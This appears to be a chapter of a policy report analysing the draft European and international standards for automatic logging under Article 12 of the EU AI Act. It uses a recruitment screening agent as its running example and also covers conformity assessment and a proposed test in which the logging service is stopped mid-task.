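| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; reference in the Official Journal since October 2026 |

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the logging standard is due to be published. Under EU law, a harmonised standard is one adopted on the basis of a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend this request or issue a new one. The request expressly allows for changes to the deadlines, and the Commission has replaced a request before. That replacement came nine months after CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. A similar gap now would leave the logging work without a valid request for part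 of 2027.

Even if the standard is published on schedule, only six months will remain before the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment on 2 December 2027. In that time the Commission must assess the standard and publish its reference, and providers must adapt their products. The Commission can act quickly. The European Parliament says EN 18286 was published in October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October. Rebuilding the log of a product already in use is likely to take longer, so cautious providers will start from the draft and accept that it may change.

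As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that give the same presumption. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write them, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might instead issue guidance to fill the gap. Guidance would help a provider design its log, but would not shift the burden of proof.

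A wider reform will probably come too late for the first logging standard. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes a Commission proposal of October 2026 that would set clearer deadlines and allow interim documents to support conformity until a full standard is ready. The Commission expects its measures to cut the average development time from six years to four. Parliament and Council have not yet adopted the proposal.

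### A draft that depends on three others

In its request, the Commission wrote that "Normative reference chains shall nevertheless be avoided." A normative reference makes another document part of a standard's requirements. The May 2026 logging draft has three, to the documents on general logging techniques, risk management and quality management. All three documents were unfinished at the time, and each reference has a dash in place of the publication year.

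The request defines a chain as a standard that refers to a second one, which in turn refers to a third, so three references are not a chain in that sense. It also allows chains if every link is clear and specific. There are good reasons to refer to other texts. If JTC 21 copied the international techniques into its own standard, the two versions could come to differ, and a company selling worldwide might have to build two logs. The request also asks for standards that form one system, which is hard to achieve without cross-references. JTC 21 plans to explain how its standards relate to each other in CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, but following this guide will give no presumption of conformity.

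These replies don't address the timing. People who commented on the logging draft in the summer of 2026 had to judge requirements that were partly set out in other texts that could still change. If the risk management standard later defines a hazardous situation differently, the set of events that a screening agent must log could change without any edit to the logging clauses. EN 18286 has since been published, which leaves two documents unfinished. JTC 21 should check the logging text again once both are final, even if the procedure no longer requires it.

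Under the standardisation request, a standard that needs another one to ensure compliance must state this clearly and may not claim to cover the legal requirements that the other one addresses. A provider may therefore have to follow several standards to be presumed to comply with all the legal requirements for one log.

### Comments that wait for the next edition

If a draft skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a trade union points out during the enquiry that the text would let an agent log only successful web searches. The standard could still be published with that gap, and providers could use it to claim conformity until a new edition replaced it.

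CEN and CENELEC defend the measure as temporary and exceptional. They point out that the working groups see each draft before the enquiry, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that JTC 21 will start on the next version immediately after publication. These points answer the complaint that outsiders cannot take part, but they don't help a commenter whose correction arrives after the first products are on sale.

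The shortcut leaves other checks in place. It is available only after a positive enquiry vote, so a national body that considers a flaw serious can vote against the draft instead of only commenting on it. The Commission can also refuse to publish the reference. Delay causes problems too, because without a standard each provider has to work out for itself how to comply with Article 12. Publishing first and correcting later is defensible for a small gap, but it is much harder to justify when the standard omits events that an inspector would need to detect discrimination, since nobody can add them to old logs afterwards.

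Given the planned date of May 2027, the logging draft may take the ordinary route after all, with time to work through the comments. Some countries may submit few. In Lithuania, for example, the public enquiry on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the international logging draft, ran for about two months, and the project page shows no comments.

### Who can read the texts

National standards bodies sell these documents. Prices for the German edition of the logging draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), start at €90.50. That is minor for a software company, but a provider may also need the three related documents. A rejected applicant who wants to know what the agent should have recorded would also have to pay.

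The Court of Justice ruled on access to harmonised standards on 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. The Commission may normally withhold a document to protect commercial interests, including copyright. But the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards at issue, because their legal effects make them part of EU law.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that this reasoning applies only once a standard's reference has been published in the Official Journal. Before then, it said, the standard gives no presumption of conformity and has no legal effect, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain protected. On that reading, the Commission need not disclose either logging document today. The argument follows the Court's logic, but it means that people get free access only after they can no longer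 influence the text. The Commission responds that anyone can review and comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that large technology companies dominate the work and wanted the names of the experts' employers and clients made public. The Commission replied that it holds no official figures on who the experts represent. It cited a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The survey does not rule out industry dominance, because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the complainant asked for disclosure. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission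 ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

The reform proposed in October 2026 would create public repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law. This may not be enough for logging, because much of the technical detail is in an international document that ISO and IEC sell. If the EU cites prEN 18229-1 but not ISO/IEC 24970, it is unclear whether the public could demand access to both. The Court's reasoning suggests that it could, since a provider could not meet the European standard without the passages of ISO/IEC 24970 that it refers to. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), a comment for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, lists access to harmonised standards, and its effect on the use of international ones, among the problems behind the reform.

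## What the draft logging standards require

Both logging documents are on sale, and a free preview shows part of each. The preview of the European draft, prEN 18229-1 of May 2026, covers the definitions and the first principles and stops in the first row of a table. After that, only the clause headings are public. The preview of the international document, ISO/IEC 24970, contains more of the text but shows the draft that went to a vote in November 2025. ISO and IEC have not yet published the final text, which may differ.

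### What counts as an event

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an event broadly enough to include the page that failed to load in entry 4,117 of the screening agent's log. A note also allows a set of related occurrences to count as one event. A provider could therefore count the screening of one applicant as one event or as 30, and either count would fit the definition equally well.

The draft also widens the period that logging has to cover. Article 12 requires logging over the system's lifetime, whereas clause 5.2.1 requires it throughout the "life cycle", defined as running from inception to retirement. A program cannot log its own inception, so the aim is probably to include development and testing, and a note to the definition of an event does mention field tests and conformity assessment. Logs from test runs would be useful for agents because a provider could compare them with what the agent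 later does at a customer's site.

Clause 5.1 gives examples of events:

- changes in sensor readings, on/off signals and other inputs from connected systems;
- changes in the system's performance, accuracy or use of computing resources;
- changes in its security status;
- changes in data storage, data quality and data integrity.

These examples suit a system that monitors a pump or inspects parts on a production line. They cover the system's inputs and performance, but not its outgoing actions, such as an agent's email to an applicant. The list is only illustrative, so a provider can still log these actions, but the 2025 draft seems to have been broader. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the draft also covered changes in external factors such as users or the environment, neither of which is in the May 2026 examples.

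### What a log has to prove

The draft takes its general definition of traceability, the ability to trace an AI system and its history, from the quality management standard EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, CEN and CENELEC approved that standard in June, so the definition's wording is probably settled. The logging draft adds a stricter note for Article 12, which requires that the logs allow an authority or the provider to check the system's version and whether it stayed within its intended purpose.

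The version check works for agents. If each run's log names the model and its configuration, an inspector can see that a new model took over at application no. 250. The check on intended purpose works less well. If a provider sells its agent for any office task, no log entry can show that the agent has gone beyond its intended purpose. If the provider has excluded hiring, the first score for an applicant shows this. An inspector can therefore learn more from the same log when the agent's intended purpose is described narrowly than when it is described broadly, although the broadly described agent probably needs closer watching.

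The note mentions authorities and providers, but not deployers. An employer who doubts the score of 61 wants to know how the agent arrived at it, but a log can pass both checks without showing this. Clause 5.2.1 lists monitoring by deployers among the purposes of logging, but the definition sets no standard for what a deployer must be able to find out.

### From a hazard to a logging duty

Clause 5.2.2 requires the provider to determine the level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. The provider must also evaluate the hazardous situations it has identified using Table 1, which pairs questions about them with additional requirements. The first question is whether any of the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must follow a rule on how long to keep the logs. Despite the table's title, "Traceability levels", its first row works more by adding a requirement than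 by assigning a grade such as low, medium or high.

The draft defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with fundamental rights. According to a note, interference counts even if the person is unaware of it. This is important in recruitment, where rejected applicants seldom learn how the employer ranked them.

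For the screening agent, the hazard could be the model's tendency to give lower scores to CVs with gaps. The hazardous situation arises when the agent scores someone who took parental leave, and the harm is discrimination. If somebody notices the harm before the interviews, the employer can rank the applicants again, but once it has filled the post, the harm is irreversible.

These definitions come from CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228. Under that draft, the provider starts from the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the characteristics of the system that affect risk, and then looks for hazards and hazardous situations. The provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The draft requires these criteria to be objective but does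 not specify acceptable levels of risk.

This gives providers a lot of influence over their own logging duties. Table 1 applies to the hazardous situations that the provider has identified, so a provider that overlooks or ignores one has fewer questions to answer. An authority could object, but it would have to show that the risk analysis was poor before it could challenge the log.

The two drafts also depend on each other, although the Commission asked the standards bodies to avoid chains of references. The logging draft refers to prEN 18228, whose only normative reference is to the logging draft, under its old title.

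### Five groups of events

Clause 5.3 covers how to identify the events to log, and one of its subclauses is on "continual reassessment". Reassessment makes sense because, as the introduction to the international draft points out, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and what is important can change as users' needs change or as the system interacts with other AI systems. This applies strongly to agents, whose tasks nobody knows in advance. But reassessment only improves future logs. If a provider realises in March that its agent should have recorded which web pages it opened, the logs for people who applied in February will still lack that information.

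Clause 5.4 deals with storage, retention, protection and privacy in less than a page. Clause 5.5 then sorts the events to log into five groups, which correspond to the purposes in Article 12:

| Clause | Events | Purpose in Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5.2 | Events that help to analyse hazardous situations relevant to a system "presenting a risk" | Identifying risks |
| 5.5.3 | Other events that help to analyse hazardous situations | Identifying risks |
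| 5.5.4 | Events that indicate a potential substantial modification | Identifying substantial modifications |
| 5.5.5 | Events for post-market monitoring | Post-market monitoring by the provider |
| 5.5.6 | Events that help the deployer to monitor the system | Monitoring by the deployer |

The first two groups differ because "presenting a risk" in EU product law covers only potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. The heading of clause 5.5.3 is wider and includes hazardous situations that can present any risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that discriminates against everyone over 55 would belong in the first group, while a single mix-up between two people with the same name might belong only in the second.

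DIN's contents list for the German edition shows another table, "Summary of events to log". The table probably summarises kinds of events rather than giving a fixed list of entries such as searches and emails, because clause 5.5, according to the draft's introduction, sets requirements for *how to determine* which events the system logs.

### From Article 12 to one log entry

The parental leave example shows how the layers are meant to connect. Article 12(2)(a), in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, requires that the system can log events relevant for identifying situations in which it may present a risk. Clause 5.2.1(a) repeats this as a design requirement. Following the risk management draft, the provider identifies lower scores for applicants with a gap for parental leave as a hazardous situation. Clause 5.5.2 then calls for logging events that help to analyse that situation.

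The provider finds a suitable technique in the international draft, which lists the detection of unwanted bias as a trigger for logging. It adds a monitor that compares the average scores of applicants with and without such a gap, and that writes an entry when the difference passes a threshold. With invented figures, the entry might look like this:

| Time | Source | Type | Content | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
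| 13:05:12 | Bias monitor | Alert | Average score 52 with a gap for parental leave, 64 without; 180 applications scored | High |

The employer now knows that something may be wrong and can still stop the run. To find out why, somebody would need the individual scores and the model's summaries of the CVs. The clauses require the provider to log those entries only if it decided that they, too, help to analyse the situation. Another provider could log only the alert and argue that it had followed every step.

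### The biometric clauses

Clause 5.6, on remote biometric identification, takes up about as many pages as all five groups of events together, because Article 12 itself lists what these logs must contain and the clause's headings follow that list. The German edition's table of contents omits the heading on the reference database, presumably by mistake, since the Act requires that item.

The Act requires a log of the period of each use, and the draft makes this more precise by defining "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active and performing biometric identification. The draft also distinguishes checking one known person against a database from checking a stream of people against a watchlist. When police compare a suspect's photograph with a database of known criminals, the use may last seconds. A camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist could run for weeks,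 and its log would then have only one start time and one end time. The two cases probably need different rules, which the separate definitions make possible.

An inspector can check the items on the Act's list without reading the provider's risk analysis. The draft's headings do not suggest a similar list for recruitment.

### Risk as the basis of the international draft

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which DIN put on sale in German and English that December, has no normative references. Clause 6.1 calls risk the "primary driver" for monitoring and controlling AI systems. The developer has to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones it should log. For example, the screening agent might detect every page load, treat only those of pages about the applicant as relevant, and log only the ones that changed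 the score.

This draft gives logging narrower purposes than Article 12 does. Clause 5.7.2 requires logs to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and to help monitor the system in proportion to its risks. The clause does not mention substantial modification, a concept from EU law, so the European draft has to add it.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The Slovenian edition of the draft, whose text is in English, says log entries "should be timestamped". Where an entry has a timestamp, its accuracy *shall* suit the type of event and its role in the intended purpose. Entries should appear in the order in which the events happened, where this is technically feasible. The draft requires the log to support tracing between several events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically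 feasible. A provider that judged tracing unnecessary could leave the 12,000 entries of the screening run without links. That would be reasonable for a machine that sorts parcels, but it would make an agent's log nearly useless, because the score of 61 makes sense only together with the steps before it.

The draft balances this freedom with a duty to give reasons. The technical documentation must cover 14 points where they apply. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them to log, the precision of its timestamps, and any limits due to privacy or computing resources. It must also specify what happens when logging fails, for example when the log's memory is full. A provider that chose not to log successful web searches would have to justify that choice in writing. This requirement is a safeguard, although a weak justification may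 go unnoticed until an incident occurs.

The logging component may be part of the AI system or an external service, in software or hardware. This suits agents well because either the program that carries out the tool calls or a separate monitoring product can write the log. The draft also notes that logging can slow a system down and increase its footprint.

### What triggers an entry

The draft arranges the triggers for logging by where they come from:

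| Origin | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests, outcomes of user requests, transmission of user information |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift, logging of model development for audits |
| Human oversight | No further headings |

In the screening run, the employer's instruction is a user request and the finished ranking is its outcome. About 12,000 steps come between the two, and most don't fit any heading. The page that did not load would probably count as a software error, and a CV in an unusual format as an outlier input.

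Two of the headings fit agents less well than they first appear to. "User information transmission" would not cover an agent sending an applicant's name to a search engine, because the draft defines an AI user as an organisation or entity that uses AI products or services. Here the user is the employer, and the applicants are only the people whom the data concerns. The heading on inputs outside the system's domain is useful for a system that reads X-rays, where a holiday photo would be a warning sign. For an agent meant to do any office task, it is hard to name an input that would be out of domain.

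For human oversight, VDE mentions interventions by users or operators. A manager who stops the agent before it sends the invitations clearly intervenes, but it is less clear whether one who clicks "approve" after two seconds does. That click could be the most important entry in the log if a rejected applicant complains. The draft defines handing control of a system to a person and taking it back, but these terms come from a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems and fit a driver taking the wheel better than someone approving one step.

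### What an entry contains and who may read it

A log entry can include a timestamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the recorded data itself and an indicator of severity. Clause 8 of the draft has separate parts for required and recommended information, but only their headings are public. VDE's summary combines the two and mostly covers errors. It lists the error code and message, the severity and impact, the state of the system, and how the system handled the error, including retries, fallbacks, notices to the user, escalation and recovery. The rest is timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

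This would improve entry 4,117 considerably. The employer could see whether the agent tried the page again, whether it carried on without it and whether it told anyone. The summary would be much less useful for application no. 212, where the agent opened the profile of a different person with the same name. The page loaded normally, so there was no error to describe. An agent's worst mistakes may happen this way, while every tool is working properly.

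VDE reports that only logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes should remain in long-term storage, with secure backups. An officially adopted set of rules, called a governance scheme, determines who can read, write or delete logs. Third parties get access only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. The clause has separate headings for AI users, AI providers and third parties. Rejected applicants could fall only under the last, although much of the log is about them.

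Annex A gives an example of an information model and a data structure, but it is informative, not binding, so two providers can both follow the standard and produce logs in incompatible formats. BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a standard with the same title on the website of the British national standards body, proposed common log formats with machine-readable schemas and possibly an open-source library. The proposal, which started from a November 2022 draft of the Act, described basing logging on each system's actual risks as impossible for a standard, and suggested an extensible format instead. The 2025 draft leaves the format open and makes risk the basis for choosing which events to log.

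A common format would have been especially useful for agents, because a full trace of the screening run has to combine records from four companies. But a format agreed in 2023 would have lacked fields for much of what agents do today.

### Can a risk-based method reach an agent's actions?

Several general provisions in the drafts cover tool calls, delegation to another agent and approval by a person, although none of the trigger headings mentions them.

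Tool results are the easiest case because the European draft adopts the Act's definition of input data, which includes data that a system acquires directly and uses to produce an output. A web page that the agent opens and uses for a score meets this definition. The international draft covers tool calls, since it requires logging of events related to inputs or outputs and of events that the system's components cause or observe. It lists communication between the system and its components, and the use of external data, as possible sources of information. For delegation, it mentions "decision handoffs" and "multi-model coordination" between interacting AI systems as sources. Its examples of decisions include approving a transaction, with or without a person involved.

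The risk management draft supports the same reading. Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, so a provider has to consider what happens when its agent receives instructions or data from someone else's agent.

Most of these passages are weak because they only describe what a log *can* contain. The binding rule requires the provider to select events based on risk, but the provider of a general-purpose agent cannot list the hazards of every office task. It could instead assess the risks of each tool the agent uses. An agent may have 20 tools and millions of possible tasks, and sending an email to an outsider or opening a personnel file carries similar dangers whatever the task is. Assessing risk by tool would lead the provider to log tool calls without having to foresee particular tasks, such as a hiring round.

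The public text does not require a provider to log an agent this way, and the drafts may also accept a poor log. A provider could record only the instruction, the final ranking, any errors and a monthly accuracy figure, and point to a heading for each. An inspector who also wanted the tool calls would have to show that the risk analysis was inadequate.

JTC 21 could easily improve this by adding tool calls, delegation and approvals to the examples in clause 5.1. Examples are not binding, but a provider that left these events out of its logs would find it harder to call the omission normal practice. The present examples already include temperatures in degrees Celsius and data streams from internet-connected devices, which weakens the objection that a standard for all sectors should not name current technologies.

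### A fixed list: the recorder in automated cars

When the proposal on BSI's website came before JTC 21, the Commission's observers thought that logs might not need to be transmitted in real time, and that a "blackbox" from which someone retrieves the data when needed could be enough. Cars with automated driving already have such a box. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself within its lane, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving.

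Doherty (2021), who co-chaired the UN working group on these recorders, describes its aim in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*. The recorder should let investigators establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of the automated system and the driver. They most need to know whether the person or the car was driving.

The regulation answers this with a list of occurrences. They include switching the system on or off, a request that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure. Its main differences from the drafts for AI systems are these:

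| | UN Regulation 157 | Draft AI logging standards |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of events | Listed in the regulation | Selected by the provider according to risk |
| Time | To the second, accurate to within one second | As accurate as the event and the intended purpose require |
| Software version | Identifiable for every recorded occurrence | Part of the definition of traceability |
| Storage | A note suggests room for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use | Depends partly on whether harm is irreversible |

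A fixed list lets experts argue about individual words before anyone builds the product. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules, mentions a change from "Abortion of Lane Change Procedure" to "Abortion of Lane Change Manoeuvre". A test engineer can abort a lane change on a track and check whether the recorder stores it, but it is much harder to design a test for "events supporting analysis of hazardous situations".

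The car recorder also has a narrower purpose. The same report notes that the UN working party on automated vehicles did not regard liability as the primary goal of the storage requirements, although the data could be used for it. Article 12 logs must serve several purposes, which makes it harder to agree on a short list.

A list of what to record suits lane keeping because the system has few states and one job. For automated driving in general, the UN group had to work out its requirements afresh. Chen and Hynd (2025) gave technical advice in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* on which data the next recorder should store, both for monitoring safety performance and for investigating incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the group's guidance has since moved into an annex of the new regulation on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs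 also records that Sweden asked at one session about aligning the storage provisions of Regulation 157. Such a list can go out of date even for cars, and office agents change faster than cars do.

Some events still recur in every agent's work. Whether it ranks applicants or books travel, an agent receives instructions, calls tools, waits for approval or passes work to other agents. JTC 21 could require logs of a few such events and leave the rest to the risk analysis. Its draft already combines the two methods for biometric systems, which must log the items listed in the Act and the events the provider selects.

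## How conformity assessment tests a system's logging

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone has to check that it can produce the logs Article 12 requires. For job-screening software, Article 43 gives this task to the provider itself. The system has no real users at that point, so the assessor can examine only its ability to log, the documents describing that ability, and perhaps some logs from test runs. Authorities will probably examine later logs from real use only when they have a reason to.

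### Who carries out the assessment

The conformity assessment route depends on why a system is high-risk. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) set out the routes in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work at Germany's national accreditation body, which monitors the organisations that assess products, but the views in the article are their own.

| Type of system | Assessor | Procedure |
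|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider | Annex VI |
| Biometrics (point 1 of Annex III) | A notified body; the provider may do it alone only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VII or VI |
| Regulated products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Depends on the product law; often a notified body | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII |

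Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, so the provider of the screening agent follows Annex VI, the internal control procedure. According to the copy in SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), the provider has to check three things:

- its quality management system complies with Article 17;
- the technical documentation shows that the AI system meets the Act's requirements, which include logging;
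- the development process and the arrangements for monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

Annex VI requires the provider to examine documents but does not require it to run the agent. A provider could therefore approve a log because its documentation looks excellent, without retrieving a single entry.

Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors that have contracts with the companies they assess. The conflict of interest is greater in recruitment, where providers assess their own systems. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment as a starting point on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety but less with the different risks of these systems. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to recruitment without a new law. For now, the first outsider to look at the screening agent's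 log may be an inspector following up a complaint.

Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It also carries out periodic audits.

Providers of biometric systems need a notified body until a cited standard or common specification covers logging, however good their logs are. They can choose internal control only if such standards or specifications exist and they have applied them in full. The provider of a screening agent, by contrast, can assess its own product with or without a standard.

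### What changed for regulated products

The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed the rule for regulated products in Article 43(3). Jacobs and colleagues finished their article in March, so they describe the old version, which added only the parts of Annex VII on technical documentation to the product law's procedure. The new version also adds the parts on quality management and its later surveillance. For an agent that is a medical device, the notified body will now also examine how the manufacturer keeps the logging intact across updates.

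Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. The amendment confirms this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover *all* of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that has not applied one for logging, for example, cannot use this option.

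Notified bodies that already work under a product law may assess AI in products covered by that law for a transitional period. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises, but it must delegate the work to notified bodies. These assessments will mostly cover biometric systems from companies that also built the underlying model.

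The amendment also lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body can apply to assess. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both, even though the second code is meant only for what the others don't cover. A notified body approved only for generative AI may therefore be unsure whether it can assess such an agent. The Commission can amend the list, and it should clarify this before the product rules apply in August 2028.

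### What an assessor reads

Three sets of documents contain most of the evidence about logging:

| Evidence | What an assessor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Which events the agent logs and why, where the entries go, and how the provider tested this |
| Instructions for use | Whether an employer could collect, store and interpret the log |
| Quality management procedures | Who checks the logging after an update, and who acts when it fails |

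Annex IV of the Act, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, has no separate heading for usage logs. A provider may therefore spread this information across its chapters on system architecture, human oversight and post-market monitoring, and an assessor has to gather it and check that it is consistent. If the provider states in the oversight chapter that a manager can review every web page the agent opened, it should explain in the architecture chapter where the agent stores those pages.

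Annex IV requires test logs and test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. These are the best evidence for an assessor because they come from the agent's actual behaviour. The provider must also list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe in detail its own solutions for meeting the requirements.

Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The amendment leaves the form's design to the Commission. If the form has only a line or two for logging, an inspector will learn little about a small provider's agent from its file.

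The provider could easily test the instructions for use by giving them and a log from a test run to someone outside the development team and asking why applicant no. 138 scored 61. If that person cannot find the page that failed to load, an employer probably won't either.

Article 17 requires written procedures for, among other things, testing before, during and after development, managing modifications, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. "Records" means all relevant documentation and information, so the procedures should cover more than the agent's logs. An assessor can ask to see how the company used these procedures the last time something went wrong.

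### Real logs come later

A provider's agent can log perfectly in the test environment and pass the assessment, then lose entries at a customer's site, where the mail server is slower or an administrator has changed a setting. Only logs from real use can show that entries are being lost.

Market surveillance authorities can obtain those logs from the provider and the employer. Under the amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documentation that companies create or maintain under the Act. An equality body might do this if it suspects the agent of rejecting everyone over 55. The authority must request the material from the provider or the employer where necessary. If the documents do not settle the matter, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

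The AI Office can order a company to explain any system the Office supervises and to retain any data needed for an investigation. Such an order could preserve logs that the company was about to delete, but it cannot supply entries that the agent never wrote.

### EN 18286, the first finished standard

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard of the set that a provider can rely on. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported its publication on 30 July. The European Parliament's October publication date is when the standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date from which it applied.

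*EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the Estonian standards body EVS, links EN 18286 mainly to Article 17. A provider that follows the standard therefore has the presumption of conformity for the first check in Annex VI, on quality management, but not for Article 12.

The final text is on sale. The Slovenian edition of the October 2025 draft, which CEN sent to its members for comment, defines quality as compliance with the regulatory requirements. The draft distinguishes this from the definition in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, an agent that fills job vacancies in a day is of poor quality if its log is inadequate, even if the employer is pleased with it.

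The draft lists record-keeping among the essential requirements for which a provider needs a compliance strategy. It has clauses on verification, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and nonconformities (failures to fulfil a requirement). Corrective action for a nonconformity means removing its cause and preventing a recurrence. If the screening agent lost 200 entries one afternoon because its logging service stopped, the provider would have to find out why it stopped as well as restart it.

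A provider could do all of this conscientiously and still have decided at the outset to log too little. EN 18286 helps a company manage its logging but does not specify what an adequate log contains.

### Record-keeping as a list of checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) is an attempt to connect the Act's legal text with practical checks. It groups the Act's obligations under 11 headings, splits each into smaller requirements, and assigns one or more verification methods to each requirement, drawing on standards, audit manuals and scientific papers.

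They distinguish two types of method. A *control* checks processes, for example whether a company has a procedure and follows it. A *test* measures how the system behaves under specified conditions. They also state whether each method applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

Record-keeping has four checks:

| Check | What the assessor confirms | Type | Applies to |
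|---|---|---|---|
| Operational logs | A logging system is in place and supports record-keeping and monitoring after sale | Control | Final product |
| Version control | The company can trace and reproduce earlier states of the system | Control | Data and model |
| Model and dataset lineage | The history of models and data is complete enough for audits and incident analysis | Control | Data and model |
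| Retention and deletion | The company has policies for keeping and deleting records, in line with data protection law | Control | Processes |

Two more checks, under human oversight and accountability, require logs that reveal tampering. These are also controls, so none of the six methods that deal with logs requires anyone to trigger an action and check that the system logs it correctly. Robustness, by contrast, has several tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks.

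Buscemi and colleagues also wrongly cite Article 18 as the source of the duty to retain automatic logs. Article 18 covers keeping technical documentation and related papers, while the provider's duties on logs are in Articles 12 and 19. An assessor who relied on Article 18 could check the documentation and overlook the logs.

The mapping is still useful as a checklist, and Jacobs and colleagues present it as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. The version check would catch a common weakness of agents, since a provider cannot rerun last month's applications if it cannot restore the model it used then. Their case study of software that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of Scania's vehicles is less helpful for agents, and they point out that no conformity assessment under the Act currently applies to AI in vehicles.

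### Stopping the logger in the middle of a task

Buscemi and colleagues list "chaos engineering" among their robustness tests, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a realistic environment to see how a system responds. An assessor can test logging the same way by switching off the logging service while the agent is working. The international draft on logging requires the provider to document what happens when logging fails, so the assessor can compare the agent's behaviour with that description.

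The Act does not prescribe such a test. For the screening agent it might go like this, with illustrative figures:

1. The tester sets up the version intended for sale with 20 invented applications, a test mailbox and a test web server. The mailbox and the server keep their own records of everything the agent does.
2. The agent processes all 20 applications without any fault. The tester compares its log with the independent records, to make sure that the two match under normal conditions.
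3. In a second run, the tester stops the logging service while the agent is working on application no. 8, and restarts it after five minutes.
4. The tester compares the records again and looks for any action that is missing from the log.

The agent passes if it alerts a person within ten seconds, if the log shows when recording stopped and resumed, and if every tool call in the independent records also appears in the log. One reasonable exception is that a call already under way when the service stopped may lack its result, as long as the log marks the call as incomplete.

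| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Stops before the next tool call and alerts a person | Pass |
| Alerts a person and continues, saving entries elsewhere and adding them to the log later | Pass, if no entry is missing |
| Alerts a person and continues without any record | Fail |
| Continues without a record or a warning | Fail |

The third outcome is debatable, because a person has been alerted to the fault and could stop the agent. But the agent may send 15 invitations before anyone reads the alert, and nobody could later reconstruct how it chose those applicants. Halting a hiring round for five minutes would do the employer little harm.

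For some systems, halting when the log fails could be dangerous. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a system that suggests doses of anaesthetic during an operation. If it stopped, the patient could come to harm, so it would be better for the system to give a warning and keep running with a gap in the log. The pass criterion therefore depends on the intended purpose, which is a problem for an agent that does any office task. Its provider could instead set the rule for each tool. For example, the agent might keep reading documents while the log is down, but not send emails or change records.

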